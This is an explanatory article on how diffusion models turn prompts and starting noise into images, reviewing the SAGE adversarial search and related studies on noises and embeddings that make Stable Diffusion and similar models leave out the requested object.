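# How learned token embeddings and starting noise can override the prompt in text-to-image diffusion models

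## How does a diffusion model turn a prompt and random noise into an image?

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a text prompt describing it and a starting noise, which is an array of random numbers. The model removes a little of the noise at a time, with the prompt influencing each step, until a picture remains. Much of the research on how these models fail uses Stable Diffusion, one of the best known, which was released in 2022 with weights that anyone can download.

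Normally the prompt determines what the picture shows, and the noise determines details the prompt leaves open, such as an animal's pose or the colour of a sofa. But in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) found starting noises that, with the prompt "A photo of a cat", lead to a natural-looking picture with no cat in it. They also found a vector, a list of numbers matching no real word, that makes the model draw a car when they append it to the same prompt. Neither result requires changing the model's weights.

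### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion models learn from spoiled pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that Stable Diffusion and many other models build on. Take a training image x_0, written out as a long list of numbers, and blend it with Gaussian noise ε, a list of the same length whose entries are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

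x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to T, with T = 1000 in their experiments, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t increases. When ᾱ_t is 0.25, the blend contains the image at half strength and the noise at 0.87 of full strength. By step 1000, ᾱ_t is about 0.00004 in their schedule, so the image is at roughly 0.6% of full strength and the blend is almost pure noise. This process, called the forward process, involves no learning.

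The learning lies in the way back. A network ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights, receives the blend, the step number and a numerical form of the caption, c. It outputs an estimate of the noise that went in. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared error, averaged over images, captions, steps and draws of noise:

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

(Ho and colleagues trained without captions. The c belongs to the text-to-image versions.) Estimating noise may look like a roundabout way to learn about pictures, but anyone who has the blend and knows the noise also knows the image. Solving the blending formula for x_0 turns the network's noise estimate into an estimate of the clean picture:

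x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) / √ᾱ_t

Generation starts at step T with pure noise. The first estimates of the picture, x̂_0, are vague because almost any image could lie under that much noise. The sampler therefore moves only a short way toward x̂_0, to a slightly cleaner array x_{t−1}, then runs the network again and repeats. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the starting array, unlike every noisy array used in training, has no real image underneath.

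Stable Diffusion does all of this on compressed images, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The method first trains an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. One compresses an image into a small array called the latent, and the other restores the image from it. The diffusion process then runs on latents, and only the last one is decoded. A 512 × 512 colour image takes 786,432 numbers, while its latent in Stable Diffusion takes 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. The starting noise is an array of the same size as the latent, and each of its 64 × 64 positions corresponds roughly to a block of 8 × 8 pixels.

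### One prompt and one noise give one image

In the original sampler, each step except the last also adds a bit of fresh noise, so the same x_T can end in very different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one can leave the fresh noise out and keep the trained network as it is. Their sampler, DDIM, takes the current estimate of the clean picture and the current estimate of the noise, and blends them again at the next lower noise level:

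x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)

(They write α_t for what Ho and colleagues call ᾱ_t, which often causes confusion.) Nothing on the right-hand side is random, so once the sampler's settings are fixed, the whole chain of steps is a deterministic function. The image can be written as G(p, z), where p is the prompt and z is the starting noise x_T. All remaining randomness comes from z, as Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also stress in *Noise Projection*.

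With a deterministic sampler, a cat that is missing from the image for a given p and z will be missing every time, so we can call z a bad starting noise. With a random sampler, we could only say how often the cat would be missing. The starting noise also helps determine an image's broad content, not just its fine texture. Song and colleagues generated images from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps, and in many cases 20 steps gave the same image as 1000 apart from minor details. Their models received no text, so the broad content came from the noise and the weights alone.

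*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "noise". Training mixes the noise ε into a real image at some step t, while generation begins from the noise x_T. Both are Gaussian, but x_T is the only one of the two that a user of the finished model can choose, usually through a seed number.

### From words to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector is called the token embedding, and in the first versions of Stable Diffusion it has 768 entries. The embedding for "cat" is the same in every prompt, whether the prompt describes a black cat or a wooden one.

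The text encoder, a second network, then mixes these vectors and outputs a new vector for each position. The new vector for "cat" also depends on the words before it. This new sequence of vectors is the text encoding, and the image network receives nothing else from the prompt.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder's input always has 77 positions. "A photo of a cat" fills seven of them: a start token, five words, and an end-of-sequence token. Padding tokens fill the other 70. The output at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones, so the end-of-sequence token, which comes after all the words, gathers information from the whole prompt.

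Inserting a vector before the encoder can therefore change far more of the encoder's output than overwriting one after it. If a learned vector is inserted before the encoder, right after "cat", the outputs for the start token and the five words stay unchanged. The outputs at the new vector's own position, the end-of-sequence token and the 69 remaining padding tokens can all change, 71 of 77 in total. Overwriting a single vector after the encoder changes only one of the 77. (In encoders of the T5 family, such as the one in the DeepFloyd model, every position draws on every other, so a vector inserted before the encoder can change all the outputs.) Papers do not always distinguish the two cases. Liu and colleagues use "token embedding" both for the encoder's output and for the single vector they append, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone where the vector goes. In stricter usage, the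 term refers only to vectors that go into the encoder.

The image network takes in the text encoding through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues built into several of its layers. Each position in the network's internal picture of the latent produces a query vector. Each text vector produces a key and a value. With all of these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, the layer computes

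Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

For each image position, the model compares the position's query with every key, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. For a position on the cat's ear, most of the weight may go to "cat", while for one in the background it may go to another token. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes this as a soft alignment between parts of the text and regions of the image.

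Because the weights add up to 1, one text vector's weight can rise only if others fall. If two vectors score 2 and 0 at some position, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third vector with a score of 5 gives it a weight of 0.95 and reduces the first vector's weight to 0.05, even though the first vector's score is still 2. The model uses the text encoding at every denoising step and recomputes the weights each time, whereas the starting noise enters only at the beginning.

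CLIP has a second job in this field, as a measuring instrument. It can reduce a text or an image to a single vector, and CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Researchers use it to compare an image with a prompt, or one text with another. Image–caption pairs that match well often score only about 0.3, so image–text scores are not on the same scale as text–text scores. Two texts with a high score can also produce different pictures. For the cat prompt with the car-producing vector, Liu and colleagues report a similarity of 0.742 to "A photo of a cat" and only 0.546 to "A photo of a car", though the model draws a car. This mismatch is possible because CLIP's summary of a text comes only from the end-of-sequence position, while the image network uses all 77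 positions.

### Guidance: turning up the prompt

A model that simply follows its training tends to produce pictures only loosely related to the prompt. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with it and without it. (In their experiments the condition was a class label. Text-to-image models do the same with captions.) At each generation step the network runs twice, once with the prompt's encoding c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

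ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) times the estimate with the condition minus w times the estimate without it, so s = 1 + w. Suppose the network estimates the noise in one of the latent's 16,384 values at 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At s = 7.5, a common setting, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both estimates.

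The formula amplifies whatever the text encoding contributes, wanted or not. If an extra vector in the prompt raises the second estimate from 0.30 to 0.35, the guided value rises from 0.95 to 1.325, so a change of 0.05 becomes one of 0.375. Guidance also reduces variety. Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. As guidance increases, each class moves away from the others and concentrates in a smaller region.

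### What ordinary noise looks like

Intuition from two or three dimensions is misleading in the noise space, the set of all possible starting noises. A 4 × 64 × 64 noise array has 16,384 independent values. Its length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is close to √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly every draw has a length between 126 and 130. The array of all zeros has the highest probability density, but no draw will come near it. Two independent draws are almost at right angles to each other and about 181 apart. Their average has a length of around 90, which is far shorter than a typical starting noise.

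An array in which every value equals 1 also has length 128, so anyone who constructs a starting noise, instead of drawing one, needs more than the right length to show that it could plausibly have come from random sampling. Liu and colleagues check the mean and the variance, with limits of 0.05 and 1.05, and run a Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check of whether values follow a bell curve. These checks are useful but fairly weak. The mean of an array this size typically differs from zero by about 0.008, so a limit of 0.05 is generous. More importantly, all three checks depend only on which values occur, not on their positions in the array. Sorting an ordinary starting noise so that its values rise steadily from top to bottom would leave all three results unchanged.

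### Running generation backwards

Since the DDIM sampler contains no random step, one can also try to run it in reverse and find a starting noise that leads to a given picture. This is diffusion inversion. Blending the picture with fresh noise, as the forward process does, will not serve, because, as *MDP* (2023) notes, nothing guarantees that such a noise leads back to the same picture. Inversion instead applies the deterministic update in the direction of rising t:

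x_{t+1} = √ᾱ_{t+1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t+1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c)

The result is approximate because an exact reversal would need the network's output at x_{t+1}, the array being computed. The method uses the output at x_t instead. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that this is nearly correct as long as the steps are very small. Song and colleagues measured the error by inverting and then regenerating small photographs from CIFAR-10. The mean squared error per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1000.

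Those tests used no guidance, and guidance amplifies the errors. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this problem in the editing of real photographs. A common fix, null-text inversion, leaves the prompt unchanged and adjusts the vectors that represent the empty prompt at each step, so that denoising reproduces the original photograph.

According to the survey, the values in an inverted array depend on one another, unlike those in true Gaussian noise. Inversion may therefore return starting noise that reproduces a picture faithfully but that random sampling would almost never produce.

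## How can failures be searched for in the noise and in the prompt embedding?

The simplest way to find a bad starting noise is to draw many noises for the same prompt and look at the pictures. Komaei Koma and colleagues call this noise exploration, though the studies they describe used it to find good noises. Rare failures take many images to find. If one noise in a thousand leaves out the cat, finding one takes about a thousand images, and someone has to check them. The alternative, noise optimisation, starts from one noise and adjusts it by following a gradient. For each value in the noise, the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen score would change if that value went up a little. Each run of the model therefore shows how to change the noise, as well as producing a picture.

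Liu and colleagues searched for failures using a gradient-based method called SAGE (Searching Adversarial Failures in Text-guided Generative Models), which appeared in 2023 and then at the ICLR conference in 2024. Earlier searches had covered only the text. SAGE searches the noise and the prompt embedding with nearly the same procedure, and Liu and colleagues used it to find both the starting noises that produce images without cats and the vector that produces cars.

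### Changing one input until the object disappears

The prompt always begins "A photo of a [class]", where the class is a common object such as a cat or a train. This template is one of the easiest prompts for these models, so awkward wording cannot explain a failure. SAGE changes one input at a time. In the noise search, it keeps the prompt and adds an array of changes, d, to a randomly drawn noise z. In the embedding search, it keeps the noise and adjusts one extra vector placed after the class word. (A related search looks for ordinary English words to add.)

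Several image classifiers then score the picture. If P_i(I) is the probability that classifier i assigns to the object in image I, the noise search tries to make this total as small as possible:

S(d) = Σ_i P_i(G(p, z + d))

The paper defines the score D inconsistently. In the main text, D is the sum of these probabilities, and the search increases −D, which lowers them. In the appendix, D is the sum of 1 − 2P_i(I), which is high when the object is missing, so increasing −D would make the object more visible. The method is meant to lower the probabilities, as in the main text.

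Each update changes every entry of d at once:

d ← d − r · α · sgn(∇S(d))

The sign function sgn reduces each entry of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1. The result is multiplied by a step size α and a random factor r between 0 and 1. If α is 0.05 and r is 0.6, every entry moves by 0.03, whether its gradient was 2 or 0.0001. Liu and colleagues found that this randomness helps the search escape dead ends. After each step, SAGE moves any entry that has left its permitted range back to the edge of that range. Without the random factor, this method is projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking image classifiers.

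The noise search runs for at most 500 updates with α = 0.05 and keeps each entry of d between −1 and 1. The embedding search starts from a vector of zeros and runs for at most 250 updates with α = 0.001, keeping each entry between −2.5 and 2.5. The embedding's range has no effect, since 250 steps of at most 0.001 cannot move an entry further than 0.25. The noise search can reach its limit after 20 full steps in one direction, but that limit is loose, because a d with every entry at 1 or −1 would have a length of 128, the same as the noise itself. Even a small d would not guarantee a small change in the picture. *MIRA* (2025), a paper on optimising noise to improve images, includes a formal proposition that closeness in the noise space does not imply closeness in the images.

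SAGE can also search for a particular replacement. To find the car-producing vector, it adds two terms to the score. One rises when the classifiers recognise a car, and the other rises with the picture's CLIP similarity to "A photo of a car".

### Getting a gradient back to the noise

The update rule needs ∇S, and for the noise this is hard to get. The noise enters only at the first denoising step, so its influence on the picture passes through every later step. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product with one factor per step:

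∂S/∂x_T = ∂S/∂x_0 · J_1 · J_2 · … · J_T, where J_t = ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t

If each factor shrinks the gradient by 10%, a chain of 50 steps leaves 0.5% of it and a chain of 20 leaves 12%. This is the vanishing gradient problem. An embedding τ suffers less from it because the image network reads the text at every step. Its gradient is a sum over steps:

∂x_0/∂τ = Σ_t J_1 ⋯ J_{t−1} · (direct effect of τ on x_{t−1})

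The term for the last step, t = 1, contains no J, so some gradient always gets through. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) derives such a decomposition for DDIM and suggests, as a heuristic, that the final steps may dominate. SAGE's embedding search takes its gradient from denoising step 5, counting back from the finished picture.

Whether gradients vanish depends on the setup. In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured the per-step factors while fine-tuning diffusion models that generate human movements. Both the factors and their product tended towards zero. *ADT* (2025) describes the opposite problem, exploding gradients, in DRTune, an image fine-tuning method that stops gradients from passing through the network's input. This leaves only the part of each DDIM step that rescales x_t by √(ᾱ_{t−1}/ᾱ_t). That factor is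 always above 1, and in the original 1000-step noise schedule the factors multiply to about 160.

A long chain is also workable. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, traced gradients through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They saved memory with gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results when needed instead of storing them all. Optimising only the starting noise worked, but more slowly than also optimising the fresh noise that a random sampler adds.

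SAGE avoids the long chain with a temporary shortcut. During the search, it also mixes the change d into the partly denoised array at an intermediate step t:

z_t* = 0.9 · z_t + 0.1 · d

An entry with z_t = 1.2 and d = 0.4 becomes 1.08 + 0.04 = 1.12. The gradient can now pass from the picture back through just the last 20 steps and directly into d. The weight of 0.1 makes this gradient ten times smaller, but that doesn't matter because the sign function ignores size. The gradient is only approximate, because it measures the effect of adding d at step 20, and SAGE uses this to estimate the effect of adding d at the start.

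Once the search ends, SAGE generates the final picture from z + d without the shortcut, so a reported failure does not depend on it. Liu and colleagues also compared 256,000 pairs of images generated with and without the shortcut. The classifiers' top category differed in 0.02% of the pairs, and the probability of the key object changed by 4.7% in relative terms.

Liu and colleagues then moved the shortcut to different depths and ran 100 searches at each. With the shortcut at step 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 from the end, the classifiers stopped detecting the object in every search. At step 40 this fell to 86%, which fits the idea that longer chains lose the gradient. Human judges confirmed between 69% and 78% at every depth. Liu and colleagues think the shallowest shortcuts work slightly less well because late steps tend to change an object's style but keep its outline. With 100 searches per depth,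 that gap could easily be chance.

The sign function uses only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so a tiny gradient should work as well as a large one unless rounding errors swamp it. To fit the standard method into the 80 gigabytes of memory on an A100 graphics card, Liu and colleagues ran it with 16-bit numbers, which cannot represent anything between zero and about 0.00000006. Some of the method's poor results may therefore come from rounding errors and not from the length of the chain alone.

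### Telling a missing cat from a fooled classifier

A search can lower the classifiers' scores either by making the model leave out the cat or by producing a picture of a cat that the classifiers fail to recognise. The second outcome is a false success, because the diffusion model did what the prompt asked. Gradient searches are especially prone to it, because the gradient passes through the classifier, so the search can exploit weaknesses in the classifier as well as in the generator. *SD-NAE* does this deliberately, optimising the text condition of Stable Diffusion to get natural-looking pictures that a chosen classifier gets wrong.

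Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by requiring several different networks to agree. They add the scores of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier; Detectron2, which locates objects in a picture; and DAT, which at the time had the best results on a test set of corrupted photographs. The combined networks can still miss objects drawn in an unusual style and are still sensitive to small adversarial patterns.

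So they trained another classifier to identify objects from Canny edge maps of the ImageNet photographs. These maps are line drawings that mark where brightness changes sharply, and they leave out colour and most texture. To lower this classifier's score, a search has to disturb the object's outline, and a person is then also likely to say the cat is missing or badly deformed.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding the edge classifier raised the share of true failures from 32.5% to 77.5%. The test was small, with 40 runs, so these figures correspond to 13 and 31 true failures. Even so, the 95% ranges for the two rates, roughly 20–48% and 62–88%, do not overlap. The improvement is real, though its size is uncertain, and between a fifth and a quarter of the failures found with the full group of classifiers were still false. (When the aim is a natural-looking picture without the object, SAGE also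 uses a classifier that separates natural images from distorted ones.)

Later work often replaces such classifiers with models that can answer questions about pictures. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches over prompts without gradients. It combines 758 objects with 437 attributes, such as colours and materials, and generates 25 images per prompt. A multimodal language model then picks the best description of each image from a list, and a prompt counts as a failure if its success rate is below 80%. The language model's choices agreed with people's on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. By this standard, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 162 of the 758 objects even with no attribute added. One was badminton, for which it often drew a distorted racket or shuttlecock.

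This kind of search still picks out some of the judge's mistakes, but no gradient pushes the images towards them. It also takes many images, about 11 million to map Stable Diffusion 1.5. Because it averages over starting noises, it cannot identify which ones cause failures. *FineGRAIN* (2025) uses handwritten prompts to cover 27 narrow types of failure, and people labelled every image, so the automatic judge can be checked directly against their labels.

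### How often the searches succeeded

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues chose 20 kinds of object, from cats and butterflies to laptops and trains, and ran each experiment 512 times. They counted all relevant ImageNet categories as correct, so a picture that a classifier labelled "tabby" counted as a cat.

Seven graduate students rated the images, with three scoring each image from 1 (no related content) to 5 (a precise depiction of the prompt). An average below 3 counted as a failure. The raters agreed well. For 76.2% of the images, the variance of the three scores was at most 0.222, meaning at least two scores were the same and the third was within one point of them.

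The table gives the results of the noise searches. An outlier here is a noise that fails at least one of three checks: mean, variance or Shapiro–Wilk. For comparison, the table includes StyleGAN-XL, a non-diffusion model that produces a picture from a class label and random numbers in a single pass.

| Model | Search method | Classifiers report a failure | People confirm a failure | Outliers among the noises found | Confirmed and not an outlier |
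|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Standard gradient descent | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% | 3.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepFloyd | Standard gradient descent | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 64.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% | 81.3% |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% | 78.7% |

The last column multiplies the confirmed share by the share of noises that are not outliers. For standard gradient descent on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed 12.5% of the searches and 25% of the noises passed the checks, so 0.125 × 0.25 ≈ 3.1% of searches gave a valid failure. For SAGE the same sum is 0.807 × 0.873 ≈ 70%. (Liu and colleagues do this calculation for the standard method only. It assumes that outliers are as common among confirmed failures as among all the failures found.)

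Classifier scores alone would have hidden most of this difference. The standard method scored 64.3% and SAGE scored 100%, less than a twofold gap, while the gap in valid failures is more than twentyfold. Human inspection confirmed only about one in five of the standard method's apparent successes.

The results hardly depend on the text encoder. DeepFloyd, with its T5 encoder, follows complicated sentences better than Stable Diffusion does, but the noise search worked in about three quarters of cases. GLIDE, an older diffusion model from OpenAI, failed most easily.

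The embedding search optimises a vector with one fixed noise, but a useful vector should also cause failures with other noises. Liu and colleagues therefore generated 100 new images per vector, each from a new random noise, and counted the search as successful only if more than 80 of them failed. People confirmed success for 87.5% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 84.2% on DeepFloyd and 88.0% on GLIDE. Among the successful vectors, the average share of failed images was 86.7%, 82.5% and 94.7% respectively.

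For comparison, Liu and colleagues tried random vectors, and none worked. This is a weak baseline because a gradient-guided search should beat random guessing. The result shows that vectors that work are rare among random ones, but not that SAGE finds them better than another gradient search would.

### Could random sampling have produced these noises?

Starting noise that causes a failure matters to ordinary users only if they might get it by random sampling. Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and optimised the noise for brightness, the average value of all the pixels. After 50 updates the duck was white. They attribute this to the search moving into a part of the noise space that random sampling almost never reaches, where the network was not trained and makes large errors. When they penalised improbable noise, the pictures stayed closer to the prompt.

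SAGE has no such penalty and tests for outliers only after the search. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, 12.7% of its noises failed, which is only somewhat worse than random noises would do on the same three checks. The Shapiro–Wilk test, with its cut-off at a p-value of 0.05, rejects about 5% of random draws by design, and random noises almost never break the limits on the mean and the variance.

The variance limit of 1.05 may also explain why the standard method produced so many outliers. If the added change d is unrelated to the noise, the variance of the sum is 1 plus the mean square of d, so the typical entry of d can be no larger than √0.05 ≈ 0.22. At SAGE's step size, d reaches this limit after about nine average steps in a constant direction, or about 60 in random directions. If the gradient is uninformative and the search moves almost randomly for hundreds of steps, it will almost certainly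 exceed the limit.

The more serious problem is that an array with a spatial pattern can pass all three checks. Suppose a search adds 0.15 to every value in the left half of the noise array and subtracts 0.15 from every value in the right half. The mean stays at zero, the variance rises only to about 1.02, and the values still follow a bell curve so closely that the Shapiro–Wilk test has almost nothing to detect. But the averages of the two halves differ by 0.30. In random noise of this size, that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so 0.30 is about 19 standard deviations from zero and a user would essentially never draw it.

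Patterns like these affect the picture. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, examined them through the power spectrum, which splits an array into waves, from slow changes across the whole array to rapid alternation between neighbours. In true Gaussian noise, every frequency has the same power on average, while a pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies. When they gave FLUX, a newer text-to-image model, the prompt "A car" and noises whose values had the right distribution but the wrong spectrum, the pictures were visibly worse. They also started from a checkerboard and adjusted it with penalties based only on the distribution of single values, but the checkerboard was still there after 10,000 updates.

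Tang and colleagues make the same point about their own measure of improbable noise. It cuts the array into short pieces and checks how the values within a piece vary together. They advise against pieces of length one, which reveal only the mean and variance. But both groups shuffle the values at random before testing, which tends to destroy any pattern tied to position, so a check of SAGE's noises would have to leave the values in place. Even then, a clean result would not prove that the noise is Gaussian. Hwang and colleagues warn that a low value of their own penalty does not guarantee this, and they consider a reliable measure an open problem.

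The share of SAGE's noises that are practically impossible to draw could therefore be well above 12.7%. Sampling noises at random, with no search, gives more direct evidence of whether a user could draw a bad one. Liu and colleagues report that random noises sometimes produce the same failures, both distorted pictures and, with some objects, natural-looking pictures that lack the object, so users could draw at least some bad noises by chance.

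## Which starting noises give images that do not match the prompt?

SAGE's noise search finds starting noises that fail in two ways when the prompt asks for a cat. Some give a distorted picture in which nobody would recognise a cat, and others give a natural-looking picture with no cat in it.

### Distorted pictures

Liu and colleagues found that when a starting noise distorts the image, nearby noises cause similar distortions, and the distortions persist when the prompt changes. They conclude that parts of the noise space are poorly structured.

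A more ordinary explanation is that the noise has an improbable spatial pattern, which SAGE's outlier checks would miss and which should also spoil the picture under any prompt. The search can also fool the classifiers, which adds to the doubt. When Liu and colleagues gave the search a target class, it sometimes produced pictures that people could not make sense of but that two classifiers assigned to the target class with high confidence. One showed a white texture with black spots, a typical feature of Dalmatians.

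Liu and colleagues also got distorted pictures from random noises, which counts against the duller explanation, but they give no rate.

### Unrelated pictures or familiar backgrounds?

The abstract describes the paper's natural-looking failures as "unrelated to the text prompt" and as a sign that the noise space and the prompt space may be misaligned. But the images described in the body show backgrounds associated with the missing object.

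Suppose the prompt "A photo of an umbrella" produces a rainy street with no umbrella. The word "umbrella" probably brought in the rain, so the prompt did influence the picture, and the model failed only to draw the object itself. If the picture showed a bowl of fruit instead, the noise would have overridden the whole prompt. Pictures like the rainy street show that with some noises the prompt sets the scene but the object never appears, which is a narrower claim than misalignment.

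SAGE's classifiers cannot separate the two cases because they check only whether the object is present, and it is missing from both the fruit image and the empty street. A simple test would be to keep the same noise and change the class word. If "umbrella" gives an empty street and "basketball" gives an empty court, the text determines the scene. If both words give the same picture, the noise determines it.

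### How to trace a region of failures

To find out how far a failure extends around a starting noise, Liu and colleagues used a method from *PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023), which was built to test programs that estimate human poses from pictures. *PoseExaminer* represents a pose as 63 numbers, three for each of 21 joints. The method starts from a pose θ that the program gets wrong and surrounds it with a box in which coordinate k ranges from θ_k − a_k to θ_k + b_k.

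The method expands the box one joint at a time. It samples poses just outside the current bound, for example between θ_k + b_k and θ_k + b_k + δ, where δ is a small step. If the program fails on all of them, the bound moves outward. Because each of these tests varies only one joint, the method also checks combinations by drawing 200 random poses from each finished box and counting how many the program gets right. The reported size of the region is the length of the box's diagonal, ‖a + b‖.

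In SAGE, the starting noise replaces the pose, so there are 16,384 coordinates instead of 63. SAGE widens the region until the picture no longer fails or the noise becomes an outlier. Liu and colleagues write that any sample from such a region gives a similar distorted picture. Sampling can support this only approximately. If 200 random draws from a region all fail, one can be 95% confident that less than 1.5% of the region gives pictures that don't fail.

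### Does a non-zero probability matter?

Liu and colleagues argue that these regions matter because random sampling has a non-zero probability of landing in them. That condition is very easy to meet. With a deterministic sampler, the image changes continuously with the noise, so every clear failure has at least a tiny neighbourhood of other failures around it. That neighbourhood has a non-zero probability even if it lies in a part of the noise space that no user will ever reach.

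The probability of a box is easy to calculate, because the values in a starting noise are independent. It is the product of the probabilities for each coordinate:

P(box) = Π_k [Φ(upper_k) − Φ(lower_k)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. A box that runs from −3.29 to 3.29 in every coordinate holds 99.9% of the probability in each one, but its total probability is only 0.999^16,384, or about 8 in 100 million. A typical starting noise has about 16 values outside that range, and one is enough to put the noise outside the box.

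The traced regions are far smaller. Liu and colleagues report "normalized" sizes between 0.024 and 0.060 for the natural-looking failures. If these are average widths per coordinate, a region of size 0.024 contains less than 1% of the probability in each coordinate, and the chance that random starting noise falls inside it is below 1 in 10^32,000.

Failures could be common even if the boxes are tiny, because the size of a box shows almost nothing about how often random noises fail. For example, half of all starting noises have values that add up to more than zero. Suppose a box is centered on one whose sum is 128, one standard deviation above zero, and extends by w on both sides in every coordinate. The sum at the box's lowest corner is 128 − 16,384w, so every noise in the box has a positive sum only if w is at most 0.0078. The box can therefore be at most about 0.016 wide, which is narrower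 than the regions above.

### How often do random noises fail?

Liu and colleagues also drew noises at random and counted the failures, which is much more informative. They first ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and ranked the classes by how quickly the search succeeded. From the fragile classes, they picked five common objects: umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp. They then generated 5,000 images per class from random noises, or 25,000 for each model.

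| Model | Searches that found a natural-looking failure | Region size | Failures with random noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 32.0% | 0.024 | 2.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41.5% | 0.037 | 9.2% |
| GLIDE | 96.5% | 0.060 | 50.5% |

The noises in the last column did not come from a search, so the doubts about outliers do not apply to them. The 2.7% rate is based on 25,000 images, which puts its sampling error at only about 0.1 percentage points. If the five classes fail equally often, the chance that at least one of four images lacks the requested object is 32% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10% with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

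These rates are for five classes that Liu and colleagues chose because they were fragile, so prompts for a typical object probably fail less often. They had 75,000 images to judge and presumably relied on the classifiers, so some of the failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1 may be umbrellas that the classifiers missed.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that region size indicates how stable a model is. Ranking the three models by region size does give the same order as ranking them by failure rate, but this would happen by chance one time in six. GLIDE is also the oldest and weakest of the three, so almost any measure of quality would rank them the same way. Region size and failure rate are also far from proportional, since GLIDE's regions are 2.5 times as large as Stable Diffusion 2.1's, but its failure rate is 19 times as high. A better test would compare classes within one model to see whether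 those with larger regions also fail more often under random noise.

### Is a bad noise bad for every prompt?

The table doesn't show whether a starting noise that leaves the umbrella out of the image would also leave out the basketball. Testing this requires keeping the noise the same while varying the prompt, as two studies from 2024 did on a large scale.

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tests 1,024 seed numbers with 22,512 prompts on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step SDXL Turbo, for a total of about 46 million images. It ranks the seeds by FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. Each seed's score is based on 10,000 images. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking largely held on a second set of 10,000 prompts.

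These are the extremes out of 1,024 seeds, and the typical difference is much smaller. Using only 65 seeds that had ranked well improved FID from 19.33 with random seeds to 19.05. Both figures are better than the best single seed's, probably because more variety improves FID. FID also does not measure whether a picture matches its prompt. Some seeds tended to give grey pictures or dark borders whatever the prompt, but such pictures can still match the prompt.

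The study shows that ordinary noise leaves traces in the image that do not depend on the prompt. A classifier trained on the pictures identified with over 99.9% accuracy which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a new picture; guessing would give 0.1%. This makes the distortions SAGE found under many prompts more believable, though a dark border is a far milder fault than an unrecognisable cat.

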